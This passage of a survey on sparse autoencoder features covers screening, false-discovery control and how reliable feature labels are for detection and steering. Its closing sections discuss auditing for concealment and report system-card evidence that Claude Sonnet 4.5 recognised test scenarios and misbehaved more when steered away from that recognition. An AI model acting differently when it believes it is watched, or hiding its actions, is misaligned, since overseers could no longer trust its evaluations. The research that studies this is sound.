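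A simpler filter did better. It keeps a feature if at least half of the positions where the feature fires strongly have the same amino acid, which takes only one SAE to check. Of the 25 features it selected, 14 passed the intruder test. However, Jedryszek and Crook came up with this rule after seeing the results on the same features, and features pass the intruder test mostly because their positions share an amino acid.

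The evidence for stability is also mixed. An earlier comparison of stable and unstable features that fired about equally often found no difference in readability. Jedryszek and Crook then switched to rarer features, where other data suggested that stability would help. In a separate test on known biological concepts, stability correlated at 0.51 with how well each concept's best feature recovered it. Within a single type of concept, such as amino acids or secondary structure, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19. Much of the overall correlation came from amino-acid features being both easy to recover and stable.

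Stability is therefore useful for deciding which features to examine first, especially if several SAEs have already been trained. Running the intruder test on all 141 features cost $28.76, and training two extra SAEs to avoid some of those tests would probably have cost more.

### Contrasting two sets of text

After screening, the usual way to find relevant features is to compare text that involves the task with text that doesn't. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks features by a simple difference:

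C = (share of task prompts where the feature fires) − (share of neutral prompts where it fires)

A feature that fires on 70% of complaints and 20% of other messages would score 0.5. A feature that fires on 50% of complaints and no other messages would get the same score, although it would be a much better detector.

*Look Before You Steer* keeps the 300 features with the highest scores, then sets each to a fixed strength on held-out prompts. It discards a feature if the absolute changes in all next-token probabilities add up to less than 0.01, meaning the feature moves less than half a percentage point of probability between tokens. This removes features with almost no effect, but it doesn't test whether the rest have the intended effect.

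A contrast can also pick up any other difference between the two sets of text. If the complaints are longer or more often contain "refund", features for length or "refund" will rank highly. Ma and colleagues raised the same concern about supposed reasoning features. The best way to limit this is to match the two sets as closely as possible, for example by comparing complaints about refunds with polite questions about refunds.

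### What discovery scores say about interventions

Contrasts and correlations come from watching the model process ordinary text, so they don't necessarily predict what happens when someone changes a feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, illustrate this with an example they picked after seeing the results. Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance score ranked first barely changed that probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

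Ordinary prompts provide no information about how a model would respond to an edit in a direction in which its activations never vary on those prompts. For example, a model could have two coordinates that are equal on all natural text, with an output that depends only on the second. The first coordinate would predict the output perfectly, but changing it would have no effect. More natural text couldn't reveal this, because the two coordinates would never differ.

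The model's gradients do provide that information. If h is the activation, Δ(h) is the planned edit and F is the log-probability of the right answer, the edit's attribution is

α = average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

This estimates how much the edit will change the output, assuming the output changes at a constant rate. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every feature in that layer.

Guo and colleagues tested attribution on four models and eleven tasks. They also fitted a line predicting the output from each feature's score (the activation's component along its decoder direction). The typical attribution was 3% to 5% as large as the slope of that line, and small steering experiments closely matched the attribution. Among single-feature removals that had any effect, attribution correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, while the fitted line did so in 17%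 to 35%.

The fitted line used only the last token, so it predicted zero for any feature that never fired there. Predictions of zero counted as wrong, so the second range doesn't mean that the lines usually predicted the wrong direction.

Choosing by attribution also gave better results, finding the feature with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with 3 for the importance score and 1 for the slope. Attribution works best for modest edits. When the researchers steered with five times a feature's highest observed activation, most of the effects differed from the attribution by more than half. Attribution takes little compute and is useful for making a shortlist, but the final test should use the planned edit.

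Guo and colleagues compared the sizes of effects on the right answer, so a feature could rank highly simply because it disrupts many predictions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* guards against this by also measuring how much removing a feature hurts predictions of other tokens.

### Choosing steering features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, select features by running a small steering experiment. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most promotes. They then boost the feature after the words "In my experience," and record p, the probability of the token from the list that ranks highest in the model's prediction, and its rank r. With a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

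P = (1 − r/V) · p

The feature's output score is the increase in P over an ordinary run. Its input score measures how many of the tokens that most activate the feature are also on its list of promoted tokens.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 of one Gemma 2 model that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Boosting it moderately did nothing useful, and boosting it more made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 that promotes words for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Boosting it produced fluent text about a girl's messy hair.

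Screening features by how well their labels predict activating text could remove the hair feature and keep the "primary" one. For steering, it is therefore better to measure features' effects first, and to use the activation label only to anticipate where else a feature fires.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. An output score cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60% of features and raised the average by about 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain came from keeping more features from later layers, which averaged about 0.8 before filtering.

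This test is partly circular, because the output score and the success measure use the same 20 tokens. A second test avoids that problem. It uses AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores whether a text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows its instructions. These are the results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE result published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
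| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement when comparing their filtered features with the published result. The improvement over their own unfiltered run was smaller, at 86% for layer 20 and 21% for layer 31. These averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter. If the company's only complaint feature has a low output score, the filter will exclude that feature without providing a better one.

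### Near-duplicates

The top of a ranking often contains several versions of one feature. By default, Kim and colleagues' tool flags any feature whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.40 to another's, so that a person can compare the two. Features with different decoder directions can still have similar triggers, so it also helps to check which features fire together.

Whether to merge duplicate features depends on how they will be used. If the company reports that complaints involve 12 features, and eight of them are versions of "refund", it should count those eight as one finding. If it is building a detector, it may want to keep all eight, because each could catch messages the others miss.

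Looking beyond the top-ranked features can also help with steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set. Features with directions similar to a linear classifier's direction for the task tended to steer about equally well. The paper recommends including these features because some may be pieces of a concept that the SAE split.

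### How many features pass by luck?

Suppose the company tests whether each of its 16,384 features fires more often on complaints, and accepts any with p < 0.01. If none of the features were related to complaints, about 164 would still pass.

Now suppose that 200 features really are related to complaints, all equally strongly, and that the test detects 80% of them. It would find 160 related features and 162 unrelated ones. The table compares some ways of dealing with the unrelated ones.

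| Rule | Related features found | Unrelated features found | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p < 0.01 | 160 | 162 | 50% |
| Bonferroni correction at 5% | 21 | Almost always 0 | Under 1% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 102 | 11 | 10% |
| p < 0.01, then again on an equal amount of new data | 128 | 2 | 1% |
| p < 0.01 in each half of the original data | 38 | 2 | 4% |

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so a feature needs a p-value below about 0.000003. This threshold keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5%, but here it misses most of the related features.

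The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features it accepts. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable share. It then accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, but SAE features depend on each other in more complicated ways. Carlson developed a method that allows any dependence and limits the chance that the number of false discoveries reaches a threshold the researcher chooses.

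Fresh data works very well if the company can collect more. Splitting the existing data is less effective because each half has less power to detect real differences.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compares the activity of SAE features when GPT-2 small succeeds at a task and when it fails. The model was given 300 prompts that test whether it can work out which of two people receives something, and it got 79.7% right. With 24,576 features, about 246 would pass at p < 0.01 by chance. After the Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, 146 features remained, and at least some of them almost certainly differ between the successes and failures.

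The correction doesn't explain the difference. The failed prompts might contain unusual names, for example, and new prompts from the same templates would contain them too, so fresh data should come from a different source where possible.

The correction doesn't cover the labels either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* describes a method that selects features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on headlines, and then treats their labels as hypotheses. If a feature predicts clicks but its label is wrong, the hypothesis will be wrong. The researcher has to test the label separately, for instance by having people mark which headlines fit it.

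### Comparing features with artificial copies

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* controls false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with each other as the real features, but carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide. A classifier assigns a weight to each original and each copy. A feature's statistic W is the size of the original's weight minus the size of its copy's weight.

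For an irrelevant feature, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method accepts features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q at 10%, the study accepted 129 of 512 Pythia-70M features as related to the sentiment of film reviews, which means that at most 11 features had a W of −t or below.

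The study concludes that about 25% of these features carry real information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the method can miss related features, and a feature unrelated to sentiment might be useful for something else. The guarantee also depends on how realistic the copies are. The study drew them from a normal distribution, while SAE features are zero most of the time.

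### A test that can stop at any time

With ordinary p-values, checking results as they arrive and stopping once they look convincing produces more false positives. Researchers may want to stop early because removing a feature and rerunning the model takes time. But if they run a 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stop at the first pass, a feature with no effect will pass about 19% of the time.

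Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses e-values to avoid this problem. As *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) explains, an e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if there is no real effect. It therefore reaches 20 by luck at most 5% of the time. An e-process is a running score that remains a valid e-value no matter when the researcher stops testing.

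One can think of the test as a series of bets. In a simple version, the researcher removes the feature on one prompt after another and compares the damage with that from removing a control feature. If the feature has no special effect, each removal is equally likely to do more damage. The researcher starts with $1 and each time bets half the current total that removing the feature will do more damage, so a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. After 18 wins and 2 losses, the total is 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5² ≈ $369. Reaching that total would be very unlikely if the feature had no special effect, no matter how the researcher decided when to stop.

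To test K features at once, the e-BH procedure finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least K/(kα), and accepts the corresponding k features. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features to α, regardless of how the features depend on each other.

Khera tested 89 candidates from GPT-2 small on the same kind of task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, with α set to 5%. Six passed, so each must have had an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs drawn from a normal distribution selected none of the candidates on the same data.

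In ten runs on an artificial task with known answers, Khera's method made no false discoveries, but it found features with strong effects more reliably than those with weak ones. So it is better for confirming a shortlist than for finding everything relevant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* applies a similar idea to effect sizes, with confidence intervals that remain valid even if the researcher uses earlier results to choose the next interventions.

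### What the chosen features leave out

A readable subset is not a random sample of what the model represents, and a reasonable filter can change the mix of features. In the Boltz-1 study, 17 features passed the intruder test. Seven of them responded to an amino acid fairly generally, and ten fired on one only in particular contexts. The stability filter kept six of the seven general features but only three of the ten contextual ones, which raised the share of general features in the readable set from 41% to 67%.

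The filter also removed some of the most biologically interesting features. One fires on a histidine in a three-part pattern found in kinases, a family of enzymes. It was 114 times as likely to fire on a histidine there as on histidines in general, but its stability was well below the cutoff. Someone who looked only at the stable features might conclude that the model mainly tracks amino acids.

Selecting features can also make the methods tested on them look better than they are. Meng and colleagues found that good labels were concentrated among the low-numbered features of their SAE, which Matryoshka training prioritises. On low-numbered features that met the gold standard, SAEVerbalizer's labels agreed with the existing ones 80.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% on gold-standard features from the whole dictionary.

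Filtering features by activity before testing them can exclude rare but important ones, as the sentiment study acknowledges. The study kept only the 512 most active of its 32,768 features, so more than 98% never reached the statistical test. Its 10% limit on false discoveries applies to the features it accepted and does not limit how many it missed.

The company can estimate what it missed by checking a random sample of rejected features. One of the experts who tried Kim and colleagues' tool suggested something similar for features that the software had classified automatically. Suppose the company rejects 8,000 features, checks 100 of them at random and finds that five respond to complaints. It has probably missed about 400, although with a sample this small the true number could easily be 150 or 900. If 30 features survived every test, the company could still use them, but it couldn't say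 that they are the model's only features for complaints.

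## When is an approximate label accurate enough for the task?

A label is accurate enough when acting on it does more good than harm, which depends on the task. A rough label can help a researcher decide what to read next, because a mistake wastes only a few minutes, but it would be a poor reason to block a customer's request.

A simple rule captures the difference. Suppose someone acts whenever a feature fires, and the labelled property is really present in a share p of those cases. Let G be the gain from acting when the property is present and C the cost of acting when it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average if

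pG > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (G + C)

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the probability p that the label is correct when the feature fires has to be above 50%. If a wrong action does nine times as much harm, p has to be above 90%, and if it does a tenth as much, about 9% is enough. This rule leaves out the cases where the feature should have fired and didn't. Those misses do little harm if other checks would catch them, but a lot if someone treats the feature not firing as proof that nothing is wrong.

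The kind of evidence matters as well as the numbers. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence separately for four kinds of claim, roughly as follows:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Strong evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The label describes the feature | It fits a few selected examples | It predicts firing on new text, both with and without the property | It also handles near misses and tells the feature apart from similar ones |
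| The feature predicts a property | The two correlate in the training data | The feature predicts the property in new data, compared with a relevant alternative | It works on other kinds of data, the alternative had the same labelled examples, and someone has checked for leaks and confounders |
| The model uses the feature in a computation | The feature is active during the behaviour, or an edit without controls changes the behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Further tests vary only the meaning, control for reconstruction error and look for other routes |
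| The feature can control the model | A few chosen examples work | It beats a baseline, with side effects measured | It beats equally well-tuned alternatives, and the effect is robust and lasting |

A feature's label can have strong evidence for one task and almost none for another. Using a label to suggest a hypothesis requires the least evidence, because someone can test the hypothesis by other means before relying on it.

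### Suggesting hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. In the studies where SAEs lost to simpler methods, the researcher started with a concept, such as dogs, and wanted to detect it or make a model mention it, which many methods can do. SAEs did well in studies where the researcher was looking for an unknown concept, such as one that predicts clicks on headlines. That concept might be as familiar as surprise, but the researcher didn't know beforehand that surprise mattered, and a classifier trained to detect dogs couldn't have suggested it.

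Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, show how imperfect labels can be used to compare two sets of documents. They ran the documents through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded each SAE feature's highest activation in each document, and looked for the features whose frequencies differed most between the two sets. They then wrote new labels for the top 200 features, had a language model turn these labels into at most ten hypotheses, and had a judge check every document for each hypothesised property.

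In a comparison of responses to 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. This finding is based on a judge's reading of the responses, so it would hold even if the label that suggested it were poor. A wrong label would usually produce a hypothesis that fails the judge's check, which would waste some computing time.

Even a label that misses the main idea can be a useful hint. Jiang and colleagues compared responses in an "imaginative" tone with responses in other tones, and the feature with the biggest difference had a label about groups gathering to share stories. That label doesn't define imaginative writing, but someone who read the texts behind it would probably work out the difference.

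However, the judge can only check hypotheses that come up. Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for 61,521 of the dictionary's 65,536 features. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, removed many harmful features. A researcher using those labels to look for harmful behaviour could therefore miss it, even if the labels are accurate.

SAEs are also useful for finding faults in datasets. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) found that a feature for question marks separated harmful requests from harmless ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that a punctuation feature could distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's in one dataset, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

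It is less clear that an SAE is the best tool for this. Kantamneni and colleagues got the same clue from an ordinary classifier by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and finding that it responded most to punctuation. Jiang and colleagues' SAE method found larger differences than asking language models to compare documents directly, and it used between about half and an eighth as many tokens. But they started from an SAE that someone else had already trained, and they built the competing methods themselves.

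### Detecting a known property

Someone who knows what they want to detect and has labelled examples can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. An SAE probe takes a few SAE features as input instead. In principle, the SAE probe might work better when data is scarce or the text is unusual, because it can pick up fewer irrelevant patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used Gemma 2 9B's activations directly.

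One study tested whether adding SAE probes to a choice of five standard methods improved performance. For each task, the study selected the method that did best on validation data, then tested it on new data. This selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding them also gave no average benefit when there were few training examples or one class was rare. In a direct comparison with ordinary logistic regression, SAE probes did worse when some training labels were wrong and generalised no better to changed text.

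How often SAE probes came out ahead depended heavily on the choice of baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% of tasks, but the baselines still used only the last token. After Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

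A feature can detect a property well even when its label is wrong. One feature distinguished places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatically written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". This AUROC means that a random place in Italy scored higher than a random place elsewhere 98.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone could find this feature by testing features on places known to be inside or outside Italy, but would miss it by searching the labels for Italy.

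*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much is lost by relying on labels. Wu and colleagues took 500 feature labels from Neuronpedia and had a language model write text about each one. The features detected the concepts in their own labels with an average AUROC of 0.695. Using 144 labelled examples per concept to choose the best feature instead raised the average to 0.917.

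The 0.917 may slightly overstate how well the chosen features detect their concepts. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote most of the negative ones, so a feature could score well by picking up on style. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. The best method, difference-in-means, scored 0.942 and is also very simple. It subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and uses the resulting direction as a detector.

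### The DeepMind results

Smith and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. They tested the probes on requests from other datasets, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying). They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a harmful passage into capitals.

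An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature did worse, even after the researchers trained the SAE further on chat data. Probes with five or more features were close to perfect on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Part of the problem was that the SAE failed to reconstruct some of the information in the activations. When Smith and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance dropped by about 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set, so testing only on familiar data would have understated the loss. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap came from the SAEs learning the wrong features and how much came from the model not representing harmful intent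 as a single concept.

These results and other negative findings led the team to give SAE research lower priority, though they didn't conclude that SAEs are useless. They had used SAE features to find faults in the training data, and their experiment understates this benefit because fixing those faults presumably helped the ordinary probe too.

### Can people improve a detector by reading its features?

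In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiments tested the wrong thing, because using only a few features in a probe doesn't require anyone to understand them. Marks thinks a fairer test would have people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use.

Marks gives the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. The usual remedy is to collect data in which gender and profession aren't correlated. Without such data, a person could instead remove the features that seem to be about gender. The labels then have to be accurate enough to distinguish gender features from profession features, but they don't have to predict every activation.

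The main question is how often that situation comes up. Another participant in the discussion doubted that it would come up often in practice, since anyone willing to do that much interpretability work could create better data instead. Marks accepts that the profession task was easier than it first looked, because simply deleting gendered words also works well there.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried the idea on a small scale, with a language model in place of a person. On three tasks where SAE probes had failed on changed text, OpenAI's o1 used the labels of the top eight features to rank them by relevance. Keeping only the highest-ranked feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. The third task seemed to require all eight features.

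The gains were small because irrelevant features weren't the main problem. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the most relevant feature was labeled "mentions of living rooms". It had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Anyone reading the label would have kept this feature, which was the right choice for English. Choosing features by meaning can remove features known to be irrelevant, but the detector still needs testing on the kind of text where it will run.

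### Explaining a computation

An explanation needs more than a detector does, because the feature has to play the role that the explanation gives it. The usual test, changing the feature's strength, has to allow for the SAE's reconstruction error. If h is the activation, z the list of feature strengths, D the matrix of decoder directions, b the constant vector and e the reconstruction error, then

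h = b + Dz + e

Suppose a researcher changes the strengths from z to z′. Feeding the model b + Dz′ would change the features but also delete e. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend putting the error back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Changing one feature's strength from 3 to 0 subtracts three times its decoder direction from the original activation. If no feature changes, the activation stays the same.

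If replacing an activation with its unedited SAE reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss by 0.25, and also removing a feature brings the total increase to 0.30, most of the increase comes from the reconstruction error rather than the feature's removal. Keeping the error in the edited activation avoids attributing that loss to the feature. However, it also keeps any part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture, so the edit may understate how much the model relies on the concept.

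Even a clean edit can work by a route that the model doesn't normally use, a point that Lamsiyah and colleagues take from work by Makelov and colleagues in 2024. The earlier example with three coordinates illustrated this, with A at (2, 0, 1), B at (0, 0, 0) and an output equal to the sum of the last two coordinates. Copying one coordinate at a time exposes the mistake:

| What the researcher copies from A to B | B becomes | Output |
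| --- | --- | --- |
| Component along (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First coordinate only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third coordinate only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The third coordinate accounts for the whole effect, and neither half of the direction does anything by itself. In a real model, nobody knows in advance how to split a direction into such parts, so researchers also use less direct checks. They can set the feature to strengths that occur naturally, compare its effect with that of a random direction of the same size, and test whether the change passes through the later features named in the explanation.

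Labels have to be more accurate when they are used to explain how a model reaches an answer, because an explanation usually combines several of them. Suppose an explanation has five steps, each with a label that has a 90% chance of being right about the feature's role. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole explanation is right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Vaguer labels, such as "something about geography" and "something about capitals", make the explanation more likely to be true, but it then rules out fewer possibilities.

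### Steering

For steering, a label has to correctly describe what happens when someone strengthens the feature. Anyone can test that directly, so a wrong label wastes an attempt but is fairly easy to notice. Steering can also harm the model's other abilities, which is harder to notice, so a few good examples are weak evidence that it did no harm.

Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on the same 500 concepts they used for detection. They used each method to try to make Gemma 2 include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on each of AxBench's three criteria (concept, instruction and fluency). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

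| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing features with labelled examples improved detection a lot but made steering slightly worse, so a feature's performance at one task isn't enough to judge its performance at the other. Guo and colleagues partly explain why. A probe's prediction can fail if the output doesn't change at a steady rate, if an edit affects token positions that the probe never reads, or if the model is most sensitive on the inputs where the edit is largest.

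Prompting has an advantage in this test because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the low SAE scores, since Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader themes.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried steering again with better feature labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to features that fired often in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They dropped features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

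Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that some SAE features have labels good enough for steering. They don't show that an SAE can steer a model towards any chosen topic, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags, while Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list. This selection probably also helps explain why good detectors steered well in Jørgensen and Hansen's study but not in Wu and colleagues' study. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the check on output effects made only a modest difference. They still describe steering as controlled damage to the model and wouldn't recommend it for most products.

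The largest gap comes from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), the output-language benchmark mentioned earlier, on which steering scored 84.5 with ordinary activations and 42.3 with SAE features. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. If F is the share of answers in the right language and R is their average relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

S = 2FR / (F + R)

A method that always produced the right language but whose answers were only half relevant would score 67 on the benchmark's 0–100 scale. Both steering methods used difference-in-means on Llama 3.1 8B. Prompting the model to use the right language scored about 67.

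The gap varied a lot by language:

| Target language | Ordinary activations | SAE features | Prompt in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 97.6 | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| Ukrainian | 92.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Vietnamese | 96.9 | 11.3 | 79.9 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 6.2 | 83.8 |

The SAE worked fairly well for Chinese but was nearly useless for Vietnamese, so an average is a poor guide to whether it would work for a particular task. For Swahili, just asking the model worked much better than either kind of steering.

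The SAE may not account for the whole gap, partly because the two methods used different layers (25 for the SAE features and 20 for the ordinary activations). The SAE method also had fewer layers to choose from, because SAEs were available for only five. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that the paper gives two different values for the best SAE steering strength. Lost information doesn't easily explain the gap, because the SAE method added the reconstruction error back. The result has no direct bearing on labels, because the method combined changes across all the features and didn't require anyone to read them.

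Someone who wants a model to answer in Italian should start with a prompt, then try a difference-in-means vector, and use an SAE feature only if it beats both at the steering strength they plan to use. Labels can suggest which features to try.

### One label, two decisions

Suppose a company has 100,000 chat transcripts and a feature labelled "requests for help with phishing emails". In a test on the company's own transcripts, the feature fired on 80% of such requests and on 1% of everything else. Of the 100,000 transcripts, one in 1,000 contains such a request.

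| | Transcripts | Feature fires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing requests | 100 | 80 |
| Everything else | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,079 |

Only 7.4% of the flagged transcripts are phishing requests, but the label is still very useful for choosing which transcripts people at the company should read. At three minutes each, reading all 1,079 flagged transcripts takes 54 hours and finds 80 cases, or one for every 40 minutes of work. With transcripts picked at random, finding one case would take about 50 hours. The label is accurate enough for this purpose if finding a case is worth more than 40 minutes of someone's time.

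Now suppose the company blocks the reply whenever the feature fires. It would stop 80 phishing requests and wrongly block 999 other people, some of them probably asking how to recognise a phishing email. By the rule at the start of this section, blocking makes sense only if stopping one phishing request is worth more than 12 wrong blocks. That seems unlikely, since most people who want a phishing email can get one elsewhere. The company might reasonably accept that many wrong blocks to stop a request that could lead to many deaths.

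To get 90% of its blocks right at the same hit rate, the company would need a feature that fires on no more than about one in 11,000 harmless transcripts. To be 95% confident of that, the company would have to test about 34,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm. It could instead block only when the feature fires strongly. If that kept 30 of the 80 correct flags and 10 of the 999 wrong ones, 75% of blocks would be right, but 70 of the 100 phishing requests would get through.

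A better option would be to train an ordinary probe on the transcripts the readers have checked, then test the probe for blocking. After 54 hours, the readers have confirmed 80 phishing requests and found 999 harmless transcripts similar enough to them to activate the feature. That is about as much data as Kantamneni and colleagues used to train their probes. The company should also add phishing requests from other sources, because the flagged transcripts include none of the 20 that the feature missed.

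## Can safety work rest on a partly readable dictionary?

A partly readable dictionary can help safety researchers find problems in a model, but it can't show that the model has none. If a well-tested feature for concealment fires while a model edits a log file, someone can read the transcript and check what happened. If no such feature fires, the model may be hiding nothing, but the dictionary may also lack the relevant feature or have one that nobody can read.

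Checking more transcripts doesn't resolve doubt about whether the dictionary contains the right feature. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sometimes hides what it has done, and a 50% chance that the dictionary contains a feature that would reveal it. The auditor scans so many transcripts that a working feature would almost certainly have fired on a real case, and finds nothing. The chance that the model hides things falls from 10% to about 5%, and scanning more transcripts won't lower it further. If the auditor had tested the feature well enough to be 95% sure that it works, finding nothing would have lowered the chance to about 0.6%.

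### The hope of a complete list

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day check every feature in a model and show, for example, that it has none for deliberate deception. The 2023 conjecture that a large enough dictionary would find all the "true features" made it seem that this would only require larger dictionaries.

Current SAEs fall well short of that. Experts judged that only about half of the features in one dictionary were well explained, and even features with good labels miss some cases that fit the label. Labels also can't describe information that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which in the DeepMind tests included some that was useful for detecting harmful requests.

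Even a complete and readable list of features might not be enough for safety work. A model could mislead a person by combining a feature for what that person already knows with one for what they are likely to check, and neither feature would look dangerous on the list.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: what changed during training?

Anthropic reports its use of SAEs in system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was the first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability.

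The researchers wanted to know what the later stages of training had changed inside the model. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one version and checked that it worked about as well on others. They then compared an early version with the final one on several sets of prompts and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen. An automated pipeline labelled most of the features, and people labelled some that looked interesting.

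On prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had risen most. One promotes words like "fake" and "fraud". The obvious interpretation was that the model had become better at recognising tests. On one set of prompts, the researchers measured activations before the model had answered, so its remarks about being tested can't explain the increase there.

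The top-ten lists also included features for JavaScript code, colons in data files and sexual role-play. The role-play feature had risen more than any other on prompts about financial crime. These rankings could have supported a different explanation, so the one about tests needed a separate check.

Anthropic steered the model away from ten SAE features and four directions computed from pairs of prompts, such as "this is a fictional scenario" and "this is a real scenario". The table shows the results on three sets of prompts and includes the older Claude Sonnet 4 where the card gives a figure for it.

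| Prompts | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | It misbehaves, no steering | It misbehaves, most effective steering | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial temptations (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

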